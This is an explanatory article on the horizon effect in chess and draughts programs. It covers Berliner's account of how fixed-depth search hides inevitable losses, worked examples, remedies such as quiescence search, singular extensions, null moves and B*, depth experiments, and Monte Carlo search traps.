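# The horizon effect: how fixed search depth hides inevitable losses

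## What is the horizon effect, and why does a fixed search depth cause it?

The horizon effect is an error of game-playing programs that look only a limited number of moves ahead. When such a program faces a loss it cannot prevent, it may play moves that only postpone the loss to just past the point where the search stops, and these moves usually worsen its position. The program then scores the position as if the danger had gone. A move later, the loss is back within the search depth, and the program plays another such move to postpone it again.

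Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, named the effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he presented it as a basic weakness of tree-searching programs and one reason why the designs of the time would not reach master strength. He worked through the mechanism position by position in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

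### Searching to a fixed depth

In chess or draughts, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on. These branching positions form the *game tree*. A *ply* is one move by one player, so a three-ply search covers a move, a reply and a further move. To choose a move, a program uses *minimax*, which picks the move that leads to the best outcome if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

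Minimax would give perfect play if a program could follow every line to the end of the game, but the tree grows much too fast. A program that considers ten moves in each position has 1,000 lines at three ply, 100,000 at five and ten billion at ten. Berliner put the practical reach of such programs in 1974 at about five ply. The program therefore stops at a set depth, the *search horizon*, and applies a *static evaluation* to each position there. This is a score computed from the position's visible features, chiefly the material left on the board, without looking further ahead. Minimax then works back from these scores as though they were final results.

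Berliner attributes the horizon effect to the evaluation at the horizon. The program judges that position only by its score, so it cannot take into account anything the evaluation misses. His simplest example uses a one-ply search. White's queen can take a rook, which makes material equal, while every other move leaves White behind in material. The program therefore takes the rook, but its search stops before Black's reply, which captures the queen.

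A position like that, with a capture pending, is not *quiescent*, because its score is about to change sharply and counting the pieces is a poor guide to who is winning. Chess programs of the period already allowed for this by running a further, narrower search at the horizon. This *quiescence search* typically followed captures until no profitable ones remained.

This stops the program from giving its queen for a rook, but the program now searches every kind of move inside the horizon and only captures beyond it. Berliner located the deeper form of the effect at the boundary between these two searches. A line of play can change the order and timing of moves so that a problem falls beyond the horizon, where the program will not find it. Minimax looks for the best score, so it will select such a line if one exists and scores well.

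### A rook and three pawns

In an invented example, material is level and White, to move, has a rook that cannot be saved. Black needs two moves to win it, first a quiet move that closes off the rook's last escape and then the capture. White also has three pawn moves, each creating a threat so serious that Black must take the pawn at once. On the usual scale a pawn is worth 1 point and a rook 5, so each sacrifice loses White 1 point, and it takes two ply. At the horizon, the program checks only for captures.

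In a three-ply search where White makes no sacrifice, the three ply are some White move, Black's trapping move and another White move. The capture check then finds that Black can take the rook, and the line scores −5. If White begins with a sacrifice, the three ply are the pawn move, Black's capture of the pawn and another White move. Black's trapping move would come at ply four, but the capture check does not consider it because it is not a capture, so the line scores −1. The program chooses the line with the higher score and gives up the pawn.

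A search two ply deeper, at five ply, reaches the trapping move at ply four. The capture check then finds the loss of the rook, and the single sacrifice gets its true score of −6. But White can now make two sacrifices in a row, which delay the trapping move until ply six, so that line scores −2. At seven ply, three sacrifices again push the trapping move beyond the horizon. Only at nine ply does White run out of ways to keep it there.

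| Search depth | No sacrifice | One | Two | Three | First choice | Final balance after re-planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ply | −5 | −1 | – | – | sacrifice | −8 |
| 5 ply | −5 | −6 | −2 | – | sacrifice | −7 |
| 7 ply | −5 | −6 | −7 | −3 | sacrifice | −6 |
| 9 ply | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 | accept the loss | −5 |

A dash means the search is too shallow to complete that number of sacrifices. The last column follows from how programs play. They make one move, wait for the reply and search again from the new position. At three ply, the program gives up its first pawn and stands at −1. The new search scores losing the rook at −6 and sacrificing another pawn at −2, so the program gives up the second pawn. From −2, the choice is between −7 and −3, so it gives up the third. No delaying move is left, every line scores −8, and the rook falls. If White had let the rook go at the start, it would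 have lost 5 instead of 8.

Each of those decisions was correct by the scores the program had. Three times in a row, it chose to lose one more point rather than five more. But the five-point loss was unavoidable, so the program lost eight points in total without ever choosing to.

The deeper searches lose fewer pawns because they show sooner that sacrificing the rest will not help. At seven ply, for example, the program gives up one pawn, then stops because its next search shows that sacrificing the other two would not push the loss beyond the search depth.

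Suppose the unavoidable loss is worth *L* points and White has *k* delaying moves, each of which gives up *c* points and pushes the loss back two ply. A search of 2*m* + 3 ply finds the loss behind any *m* delays, so the shortest line that still hides it contains *m* + 1 delays and appears to lose only (*m* + 1)*c* points. The program errs whenever White has enough delaying moves to hide the loss (*m* < *k*) and they appear to lose less than *L* points ((*m* + 1)*c* < *L*). If White has three pawns to sacrifice, a nine-ply search is enough to avoid the error. With four, a nine-ply search would find a line scoring −4, and the program would start sacrificing again.

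### The trapped bishop

Berliner's own example has the same structure in a real chess position, again with a three-ply search and a quiescence search of captures only. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives the moves in modern notation. White's bishop on a4 is under attack from a black pawn on b5. It can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by pushing another pawn to c4. A human player sees at a glance that the bishop is lost and accepts it.

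The program first searches the retreat, 1.Bb3. After 1...c4 and any White reply, the search reaches the horizon, where the capture check finds that the bishop is lost. The program then searches 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level. Minimax therefore has Black capture the pawn with 1...dxe5, and White uses the third ply to play 2.Bb3. The search stops here. Black has no capture that wins the bishop, and the capture check does not include the push to c4 because it is not a capture. The position scores as one pawn lost, which is a smaller loss than a bishop.

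So White plays 1.e5 and Black takes. The horizon has now moved forward two ply, but the bishop is still under threat. The next search finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, in which White gives a rook for a bishop and the threatened bishop again appears safe on b3. On the usual count, White loses 3 points from the pawn and the bad exchange together, which is the value of a bishop, and the bishop is still trapped.

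Berliner reported seeing programs carry on like this for five or six moves and go from a clear advantage to a hopeless position. He named no program or game, so the claim rests on his word. He also said that it is fairly easy to construct an example for any given depth, and the pawn arithmetic supports this.

Commercial chess computers still showed the horizon effect a decade later. In one position that Friedel describes, Black wins easily by giving up a rook. To save the rook, many machines of the time pushed four pawns, one after another, into the path of White's bishop. The bishop took them all, and the result was a draw.

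Friedel also showed in 1983 that an opponent could deliberately provoke the error. His test position has a black knight stuck in the corner on h1, next to White's king. If White takes it, Black's king walks over to support its pawns and wins. Playing against a popular machine, the CC Sensory 9, on a low level, Friedel left the knight alone and moved his king away to f3. The machine's best plan was to move its king towards the centre, but its search now showed White's king coming back and the knight being lost. The machine gave up a pawn to push that loss beyond its search depth. Two moves later it gave up a second pawn for the same reason, and could no longer win. Friedel explains that the odd king move was essential. If White's king had stayed beside the knight, the search would have shown the knight being lost whatever Black did, so the machine would not have given up pawns to delay the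 loss, and would have won.

### Who had seen it before

Berliner credited earlier sightings of this behaviour to Strachey in 1952, Greenblatt in 1967, his own paper of 1970, and Atkin and colleagues at Northwestern University in 1971. He complained that nobody had named the whole phenomenon or properly worked out its causes.

The oldest of these comes from a draughts program that Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher, wrote in his spare time for the Ferranti Mark I, an early commercial computer at Manchester. David Link, who later got the program running again from Strachey's papers, describes the program in Resurrection, the journal of the Computer Conservation Society. It could in theory look six moves ahead, but the machine was so slow that it usually looked only three, counting both sides' moves. It then added up the material, with 1 point for an ordinary piece and 3 for a king. When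 the opponent was about to make a king, the program sacrificed all its pieces.

Link calls this suicidal behaviour and does not mention the horizon effect, but the scoring fits the effect well. A new king changes the count by 2 points, while a sacrificed piece changes it by 1. The rules of draughts oblige a player to capture when a capture is possible, so every sacrifice causes a delay. Strachey dealt with this by extending the search when one of the last two moves had been a capture.

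Programmers had been working around the horizon effect for years before it had a name. Greenblatt's chess program, the first to attract wide attention, could compete with ordinary tournament players. Greenblatt had built in a partial safeguard against the effect, a two-ply check on each new best line, and the Northwestern group used it too.

### Gains taken too soon

Berliner called the hiding of inevitable losses the *negative horizon effect*. He also described a *positive horizon effect*, which he thought the literature had largely overlooked. In the positive effect, the program takes a gain too early, or in a poor form, because it counts only gains that occur within the search depth.

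One of his positions involves an open file, a column with no pawns on it, which a rook can use to attack. White can open the file at the edge of the board at any time by exchanging a pair of pawns, and Black cannot prevent this. The strong plan is to bring a rook to that file first and open it later. A three-ply search instead selects the immediate pawn exchange followed by the rook move, because that line ends with White's rook in sole control of an open file, which the evaluation scores highly. On the next move, Black brings a rook to the other end of the file and most of the advantage is gone.

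The program also rejects the better plan because it scores lower. If White moves the rook first, Black answers with a rook move, White exchanges pawns, and the search ends with both sides contesting the file. The evaluation gives no credit for being able to open the file at a better moment. Human players have a rule not to open a file until they are ready to use it, but Berliner doubted that a programmer could easily write it down, since judging readiness takes calculation and good players sometimes get it wrong.

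In the other position, White has a pawn close to promotion, which means reaching the far side of the board and becoming a queen. If White pushes it now, Black has to give up a knight to stop it. A three-ply search finds this line and scores it as winning a knight for a pawn. White then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously hard. If White first made two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, the pawn would become a queen and Black could not give up the knight for it. Berliner compared such a pawn to money in the bank, which nobody should spend before looking at what it could buy.

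He conceded that even a five-ply search could hardly be expected to find that plan. The program lacked the knowledge that a gain already within reach may be worth more later, and a way to check whether it is. The positive effect is therefore a looser concept than the negative one, because it results partly from the cut-off and partly from an evaluation that favors taking any gain as soon as it is detected.

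The two definitions also overlap. Berliner described the negative effect as including both diversions that delay the unavoidable and diversions that make an unachievable result look achievable, but he also listed such apparent achievements under the positive effect. In his example, a white knight would stand very well on a central square, except that a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-ply search exchanges pawns and then rooks, so the knight reaches the square at the fifth ply and the pawn move falls at the sixth, beyond the search. The program has postponed a refutation, as in the negative effect, to count a gain, as in the positive one. The simplest way to separate the two is to call the effect negative when it hides a loss and positive when it counts a gain that is premature or will not last, which makes the knight example positive.

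Later writers have mostly used the term for the negative horizon effect alone. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes a 1992 encyclopedia article by the computer scientist Tony Marsland, whose definition covers only delaying moves that push an inevitable loss of material past the maximum search depth and also do harm, for instance by needlessly weakening the position.

### Three conditions

The negative horizon effect occurs only when three conditions hold: the search stops before the game ends, the evaluation misses something pending at the point where the search stops, and the side facing the loss has moves that can delay it.

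Without any one of these, the program with the doomed rook plays correctly. If the search runs to nine ply, every line gets its true score. If the evaluation at three ply could detect the coming trap, a single sacrifice would score −6 and the program would keep its pawns. If White had no pawns to offer, the same shallow search and crude evaluation would lose only the rook.

The horizon effect involves delaying moves, though people often use the term for any failure to look far enough ahead. In *Horizon effect*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, Nordlandia asked for an example in which the effect is still present today, and another member, Werewolf, posted an endgame. Muller, a chess programmer, replied that this was a different problem, because the bad result was so far off that the engine needed no desperate measures to keep it beyond the search depth. In the classical effect, the loss is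 close enough that the search finds it in some lines but not in others, and the program gives something up to reach the lines where the search misses it.

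## Which remedies work, and what does each leave uncured?

The oldest remedy is to apply static evaluation only to relatively quiescent positions. Shannon (1950) argued for this in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, before any program could play a full game of chess.

Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a rough test of stability. A position fails the test if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are available. The program would follow each line until it reached a position that passed, looking at least two moves ahead and at most about ten.

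The test covers only attacks that already exist, so a bishop that the next pawn move will trap, like the one in Berliner's example, does not count as attacked. The ten-move limit is also a horizon, since a line that reaches it gets a score even if it is still unstable.

### Following captures to the end

Quiescence search puts Shannon's rule into practice with a simpler test. When the main search reaches its horizon, the program:

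1. scores the position as it stands, from the point of view of the player to move;
2. lets that player either keep this score or try any capture;
3. repeats the procedure for the opponent after each capture;
4. returns the best result the player can get.

If *s*(*p*) is the static score of position *p*, and *p·c* is the position after capture *c*, the value is

*Q*(*p*) = max( *s*(*p*), max over *c* of −*Q*(*p·c*) )

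The minus sign is there because a good score for one side is a bad one for the other.

Suppose White is a rook behind (−5) and can capture a rook with the queen, but Black can then take the queen. White's capture levels the material, so Black can either keep the score at 0 or take the queen, which makes it −9 for White. Black takes the queen, so White does better to stay at −5, and the program doesn't capture the rook.

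Considering only captures keeps this search finite. A chess game starts with 32 pieces and the kings can't be captured, so no line can contain more than 30 captures. Most lines stop much sooner, because either player can decline to continue. Checks and quiet moves have no such limit, and including them all would make this a full search again. But a search limited to captures misses quiet moves that trap a piece, which is why the rook and the bishop in the earlier examples seemed safe.

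The option to keep the current score causes a second kind of error. It is valid only if the player has a harmless move, and a player with two pieces under attack at once has none. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, show a position in which a black pawn has just attacked two white pieces. White has no useful capture and is not in check, so the quiescence search lets White pass and scores the position as good for White. In fact, White must lose one of the pieces and ends up slightly worse off.

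In an example from *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991), a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal that Black can block with a pawn. The bishop takes the pawn, Black blocks with another, and so on. After eight ply Black has lost four pawns and it is Black's turn, so a captures-only quiescence search can again score the position as if nothing worse will happen, although the queen is still lost.

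Programmers can include more kinds of moves in the quiescence search. Marsland lists replies to check, selected checks and pushes of pawns close to promotion. He reported that the horizon effect was less apparent in programs whose quiescence searches used more chess knowledge, but that all programs still showed it. Forks and threats of checkmate were particular weaknesses.

### Looking further along selected lines

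Search extensions push the horizon further out in lines that look critical, without changing the quiescence search. When a line becomes the program's new first choice, Greenblatt's check searches two ply beyond the end of that line to test whether the reason for preferring it still holds. In the trapped-bishop position, those two ply are enough to show that the pawn push still wins the bishop. The check adds little computation because few lines become the first choice.

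It works only for threats that take one move to carry out. If the opponent needs two or more, the extra ply run out before the damage appears. Berliner remarked that programmers seldom noticed this gap, because two-move threats were rare at the level programs then played and the programs had more serious problems.

*Check extensions* apply throughout the tree. In the version Marsland describes, the program searches one ply deeper for every check in the line. Checks can delay a loss because the opponent has to answer them. A check and its reply push the loss back by two ply, and the extension recovers only one of them. A pawn sacrifice that creates a different urgent threat does not trigger the extension. A related scheme counts forcing moves as fractions of a ply. A check might count as half a ply and the capture of a queen as 0.7, so the program searches lines with many such moves more deeply.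 Berliner and McConnell called this the most popular scheme of the early 1990s.

*Singular extensions* use a more general trigger, searching deeper when one move is much better than all the others. Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu introduced them in 1988 in ChipTest, the predecessor of the chess machine Deep Thought. At a 1986 tournament, Hsu had noticed that two programs could follow a line of forced moves without either search showing who would come out ahead. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) explains why the rule suits the horizon effect. A player about to lose a trapped bishop has fewer and fewer good replies as the loss approaches, until only one is left and the program searches deeper.

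To test whether a move is singular, the program first searches the alternatives to a reduced depth and checks whether any comes within a set margin of the best move, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* page explains. If none does, it searches the best move again to a greater depth. The rule requires extra searches even when it extends nothing. It can also miss delaying moves when several are equally good. In the example with three pawns to sacrifice, White's first sacrifice is not singular, because either of the other two would do as well. Black's forced capture of the pawn may be singular, but only if the reduced search is deep enough to show what happens when Black ignores the threat.

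The 1988 work reported encouraging results in tactical positions, and in one game the extension let the machine announce a forced mate within 19 moves. ChipTest won every game at the 1987 North American Computer Chess Championship, but it also searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, against about 100,000 for its rival Cray Blitz, so it is unclear how much the extension contributed. By 1994, Berliner and McConnell were reporting that, in extensive testing, a program with the same resources did better without the extension. The Stockfish engine later used a restricted form of it.

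A program can also look for threats by trying a *null move*, a pass that the rules of chess forbid but a search can allow. If one side passes and its score drops sharply, the other side has a threat. In the trapped-bishop position, the program could let Black push the pawn, have White pass, and find that Black then takes the bishop. This catches a quiet move that the capture search misses, but it requires an additional search in each position where the program tries a null move.

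The result shows that a threat exists but not whether there is a defence, and the search after the pass also has a horizon. The method also assumes that having the move is never a disadvantage, which is wrong in *zugzwang*, where every move makes a player's position worse. Donninger used null moves recursively to control a selective search and tested the method in tournaments against strong human players and on special positions. He concluded only that the results did not rule it out as a serious candidate.

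### Friedel's test positions

Makers of commercial chess computers in the 1980s did not always disclose which of these methods they used. Friedel (2020) recalls in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* that some programmers had begun to have their machines search suspicious lines a few ply deeper, which made them harder to trick. He devised test positions to find out how individual programs worked.

In one of them, Black can win easily by advancing the king and ignoring a white pawn that is heading for promotion. Several programs tried to stop the pawn instead. They pushed six of their own pawns, one after another, to squares where White's bishop could take them. The last became a queen just before the bishop captured it, and White then had a forced win.

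A second test showed that a machine can choose the correct move for the wrong reason. Friedel gave one of the best table-top computers a 1922 chess problem by Leonid Kubbel, in which White wins by sacrificing a knight and giving checkmate at the eleventh ply. After about an hour and a half, the machine chose the knight sacrifice. Friedel was impressed, because machines of the time could not search that deep. One of his readers, Timm Deeg, then moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the machine had not found the mate. It was giving up the knight to push the promotion of a black pawn beyond its horizon, and this delaying move happened to be the solution. When Friedel let the machine run all night, it went back to a losing move.

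Friedel does not say how many machines failed each test, so the positions do not show how common the error was. The Kubbel result also weakens any test that checks only the first move, because Deeg had to change the position to find out why the machine had chosen that move.

### The same rules on both sides of the horizon

Berliner thought that moving the horizon could not solve the problem while the main search and the quiescence search followed different rules. He proposed using the same rules in both, so that a program would gain nothing by pushing a threat from one into the other. He also suggested that a program could keep a description of every bad outcome it found and check for those outcomes again at the horizon.

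He tried the first idea in CAPS-II, short for Chess As Problem Solving. The program was meant to end each line when the position had settled, rather than at a preset depth. To keep the search manageable, it had to consider very few moves. When a line went badly, its Causality Facility used a description of what had gone wrong to look only for moves that might prevent it.

CAPS-II regularly searched to 10 ply, compared with 5 for the best programs of the time, and considered 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average. Even at 3 moves per position, a 10-ply search has about 59,000 lines, fewer than the 100,000 in a 5-ply search by a conventional program that considers 10 moves per position.

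CAPS-II did well on tactical problems used to test human players, and solved some that conventional programs could not solve. It failed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved, and it played weak chess overall. Berliner attributed the weak play to tactical patterns he had not yet programmed and to a lack of positional and endgame knowledge. He expected more programming to fix both without making the search much wider. But the program could search deeply only by leaving out most moves, so a gap in its knowledge could make it miss a good move near the start of the search that a conventional program would have found.

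### Stopping when the choice is clear

Berliner's second remedy was B*, a search method he began developing in the 1970s and later implemented with Chris McConnell on the chess machine Hitech. B* stops when further search is unlikely to change the choice of move, rather than at a fixed depth.

B* gives each move two values. The *realistic* value is the best current estimate of the move's worth, and the *optimistic* value is what it might be worth if its threats succeed. Hitech obtained both from short searches, normally three ply plus quiescence search. For the optimistic value, it first gave the player an extra move, as in the null-move test. The search can stop once one move's realistic value is at least as high as the optimistic value of every other move. If a pawn can take a queen and every other move loses, B* needs to examine only one position.

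The gap seldom becomes that clear, so the program works with probabilities. It sets a target halfway between the realistic value of the best move and the optimistic value of the second best. At the end of a line, with realistic value *r* and optimistic value *o*, it takes the chance of reaching a target *v* to be

*P*(*v*) = (*o* − *v*) / (*o* − *r*)

For *r* = 20 and *o* = 250, the chance of reaching 150 is 100/230, or about 43%. The program uses the most promising move when the player chooses next. When the opponent chooses, it multiplies the chances for all the replies, because the player must succeed against every one. Two replies that each leave a 50% chance therefore give 25%. The program mostly continues the search where the chance of reaching the target is highest.

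Once the program has a preferred move, it defends against the horizon effect with a second phase, in which it tries to refute that move. The opponent now gets the extra move, and any serious threat makes the program search that line further. In the position with two white pieces under attack, Black's extra move wins a piece, so the program cannot stop there and count White as ahead. If the program finds a good enough refutation, it returns to choosing a move. Otherwise it plays the preferred move when the remaining replies look harmless or its allowance of positions runs out.

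Berliner and McConnell report that horizon effects "do not seem to occur" in B* searches, apart from those caused by the short searches, which have a fixed depth and so sometimes returned wrong values. In one example, conventional Hitech searched ten ply and made a queen move that left its bishop in danger from a pawn push. It missed the danger because a rook move delayed the threat to the bishop past the horizon. B* Hitech, playing the other side, found the pawn push after examining 118 positions, with some lines reaching 14 ply. This is good evidence that the method can work, but Berliner and McConnell did not count the two programs' horizon errors over a set of games.

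B* also did not make Hitech stronger. The B* version lost 10–14 in 24 games against the conventional version with equal thinking time, even though conventional Hitech took over its endgames. Almost all of the deficit came from closed positions, where pawns block the centre and long-term plans matter most. The B* version also defended poorly, because giving a player an extra move reveals that player's own threats much better than the need to prevent the opponent's.

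On a book of 230 test positions, the conventional program did slightly better than B* in every phase of the game. But B* gained more from extra time in the middlegame, where doubling its time raised its score by 9%, while quadrupling the conventional program's time raised that program's score by 5%. The paper therefore predicted that faster hardware would favour B*.

### The price of a wider search

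All these methods draw on the same limited thinking time. In Hitech, searching one ply deeper took about 4.5 times as long, so a rule that multiplies the work by 4.5 has to help at least as much as searching a full ply deeper everywhere else in the tree. Search time is also why programs often included checks and advanced pawn moves in their quiescence search only in endgames, where few pieces remain and the calculation is simpler.

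The value of a rule therefore depends on what the program already does. Beal and Smith (1995) tested several extension rules, alone and in combination, on a fixed set of test positions and counted how many positions the program had to search. Singular extensions strongly improved a fixed-depth search, but they worsened the results of a search that already used null moves and extended checks and recaptures. A likely reason is that the rules overlap. The reply to a check, or the recapture of a piece, is often the only good move, so the program was running extra searches to identify lines it had already extended.

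## Did deeper search and learned evaluation end the problem?

In his 1974 thesis, Berliner predicted that programs of the existing kind would "never attain the Master level of play", because the computation their search requires grows exponentially with depth. Chess programs had hardly improved since 1968. None had held a rating above Class C, which lies just below the median for tournament players.

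Berliner's argument was mostly about computing time. Every two ply beyond the usual five made a search take about 20 times as long. In his experience, a master must look 14 or more ply ahead at least once a game, and going from five ply to 14 would take about 700,000 times as much computation. He gave the example of a 19-ply combination, starting with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion had found while playing 20 games at once. He believed that 99% of masters would solve it and that no existing program could. He accepted that a master can do without such combinations when attacking, but thought that a program unable to see ten ply ahead would have to give something up against every ten-ply threat.

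His alternative was to examine about 5,000 positions in all. At a depth of 14 ply, that allows an average of fewer than two moves per position.

### Master strength by 1981

Berliner also pointed to the ACM tournaments, the yearly championships for chess programs, where programs that searched only selected moves had beaten those that searched every legal move. That was already changing in 1973, when Slate and Atkin of Northwestern University wrote Chess 4.0, which used *full-width search*, meaning it considered every legal move. According to Wall's *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020), it won that year's ACM tournament against 11 other programs, with three wins and a draw. Its programmers called full-width search "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", as quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* page.

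Cray Blitz became the first program with a master rating in 1981, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, and Ken Thompson's machine Belle soon followed. Cray Blitz began as a selective program. Marsland explains that the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and that a faster computer let its programmers stop discarding them. He considered one of Belle's tournament wins perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

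Berliner then directed the construction of Hitech, which the Computer History Museum's *Berliner, Hans oral history* (2005) lists as the first computer rated over 2400. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, master level begins at 2200, and a 100-point lead corresponds to scoring about 64%.

Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, dates the first grandmaster-strength machine, Deep Thought, to 1988. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), Deep Blue used the same combination of search and evaluation that Alan Turing had proposed in the early 1950s. The blog post *depth of satisficing* (2015) reports that the best engines had by then reached ratings above 3200, compared with 2850 for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. These engines often searched 20 ply or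 deeper.

Berliner's estimate of how quickly computation grows with search depth held up well, since Hitech's factor of 4.5 per ply is about 20 for two ply. But he underestimated how much faster computers would become and how well a program can play while it still has a horizon. A program that fails to see 14 ply ahead the one time in a game it needs to can still win if it calculates more accurately than its opponent in the rest of the game. Deeper search also makes a program less likely to choose delaying moves, as in the doomed rook example.

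Even Kasparov found it hard to tell how far ahead a program was searching. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, recounts that a puzzling rook move in the first game of the 1997 match led Kasparov's team to conclude that Deep Blue had found a checkmate 20 or more moves away. According to Hsu, a bug caused the move.

### What one more ply is worth

Thompson measured the value of depth by having Belle play against a copy of itself that searched one ply less. In his 1982 experiment, at depths of three to eight ply, each extra ply was worth 246 Elo points on average. Later fixed-depth experiments, with Belle and four other programs, gave averages between 195 and 232 points. None clearly showed the benefit shrinking with depth.

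Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, found that these experiments used too few games to settle the question. Their matches had 16 to 80 games each, and he estimated that at least 1,000 were necessary. He therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6.

| Search depths (ply) | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
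| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The value of an extra ply falls by about half over this range, and Heinz established the decline with 95% confidence. The deeper program wins less often as depth increases, but it still loses about 11% of games. The results don't show how many of those games were decided by a horizon error. Games between a program and a copy of itself may also exaggerate rating differences.

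Other experiments tracked how often a deeper search changes the choice of move. In 1997, Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 ply. From nine ply onwards, each further ply still changed its first choice in about 15% to 17% of positions. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his program, DarkThought, at depths of up to 16 ply. A new choice is not always better, and the choice can change for reasons other than delaying moves. Still, the point where the search stopped affected the move at every depth they tried.

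### A horizon that differs from line to line

These depth figures mean less for a current engine, because it searches some lines more deeply than others. The *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026) still presents engine design in Shannon's terms, as a tension between searching every move and searching selected ones, and says modern engines combine the two.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, explain how Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, does this. It searches to one ply, then two, then three, and so on. *Alpha-beta pruning* lets it skip lines that one of the players would avoid, which doesn't alter the minimax result. Two further methods save much more time but can cause mistakes:

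- *Forward pruning* drops a line that looks unlikely to matter, for example because its score is far below what the player can already get elsewhere.
- *Late move reductions* search the moves near the end of the engine's list less deeply, on the assumption that it has put the better moves first.

Stockfish also searches promising lines beyond the stated depth. A reported depth of 30 ply therefore applies to the round of search as a whole, and individual lines can be much shorter or longer. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a TalkChess forum member replying to jack512 estimated that, for this reason, an extra ply had come to be worth only about 50 Elo points. An engine gets through each ply faster but less accurately.

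This changes which losses an engine is likely to miss. Stockfish searches lines that look bad less deeply than others. A winning sacrifice looks bad at first because it loses a piece, so Stockfish can miss it even when the whole combination is shorter than the reported depth. The error is usually temporary, because Stockfish stops applying each pruning rule beyond a certain depth and will find the line if it has enough time.

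### Sampling instead of a set depth

*Monte Carlo tree search* doesn't use a set depth at all. It builds its tree through many short passes, which Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe for UCT, the most widely used version. In each pass, the program:

1. follows moves down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c*·√(log *N* / *n*);
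2. adds the first new position it reaches and estimates its value, for instance by playing random moves to the end of the game;
3. includes that result in the average of every position on the path.

Here *Q* is a move's average result so far, *N* is the number of passes through the current position, *n* is the number of those passes that tried this move, and *c* sets how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried. The tree grows deepest where results are good. As Baier notes in *Research Summary*, playing games out also lets the program take distant rewards into account. Its averages eventually converge on the minimax values, but in the worst case this takes longer than any exponential function of the depth.

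*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) showed that the method can miss *level-k search traps*. These are positions, reached by a player's mistake, from which the opponent can force a win within *k* ply. A minimax search of *k* + 1 ply, starting before the mistake, is certain to find such a trap.

Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined positions from 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random games. At ply 47, about 12% of the grandmaster positions contained a trap of level five or lower, and up to 15% of the positions from the partly random games contained a shallow trap. They thought such traps were unlikely in Go, where players win by gradually surrounding territory, and saw this as one reason sampling had succeeded in Go but struggled in chess.

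They then gave UCT as many positions to examine as minimax needed to find the trap. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, a move into a trap should score −1. On a board with a level-five trap, UCT gave the losing move −0.066 and its first choice −0.056. When they started the search inside the trap, UCT quickly identified a level-three loss. For level-five and level-seven traps, the score usually stayed above −0.15 even with ten times the effort minimax needed. These results come from example boards, so they don't show how often UCT falls into traps overall.

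UCT can miss these traps because it averages over the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has 30 moves at each turn and only one of them keeps the win. Random play then finds a level-three win, which takes two correct moves, once in 900 tries, and a level-five win, which takes three, once in 27,000. UCT chooses better than random play only after its averages begin to show which moves are good. Until then, the many harmless replies outweigh the winning one. Looking further ahead doesn't help. In the level-five trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win it had missed.

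Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that more search can make UCT choose worse moves, even when it evaluates each position perfectly. Their proof uses artificial games in which a winning player has one safe move and every other move loses. Far down the tree, good and bad moves lead to nearly the same proportion of won positions, so their averages become hard to tell apart. The proof requires an enormous value of *c*, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 passes, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues had found that 0.4 worked best in chess. But the problem also appeared in the later experiments, across a range of these artificial games.

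Nguyen and Ramanujan found a similar pattern in real chess. In 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves turned a favourable Stockfish score into an unfavourable one. They counted any change of sign, however small, so these figures overstate how often a move loses the game.

### What a learned evaluation can see

A better evaluation would also have saved the pawns in the doomed-rook example, and engines now learn their evaluations from data. Programmers wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand until version 12, which introduced a small neural network. Maharaj and colleagues report that the network was trained to predict the score the old evaluation would return after a search of moderate depth. The network takes about twice as long per position, but its scores reflect some of what a further search would find. The searches that supplied the training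 scores had horizons too, so the network could also learn their errors.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns from the results of complete games against itself, as does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began as an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero. Their networks estimate who will win, so the training target has no depth cut-off. The search uses this estimate instead of random playouts, and a second network output guides which moves it samples first.

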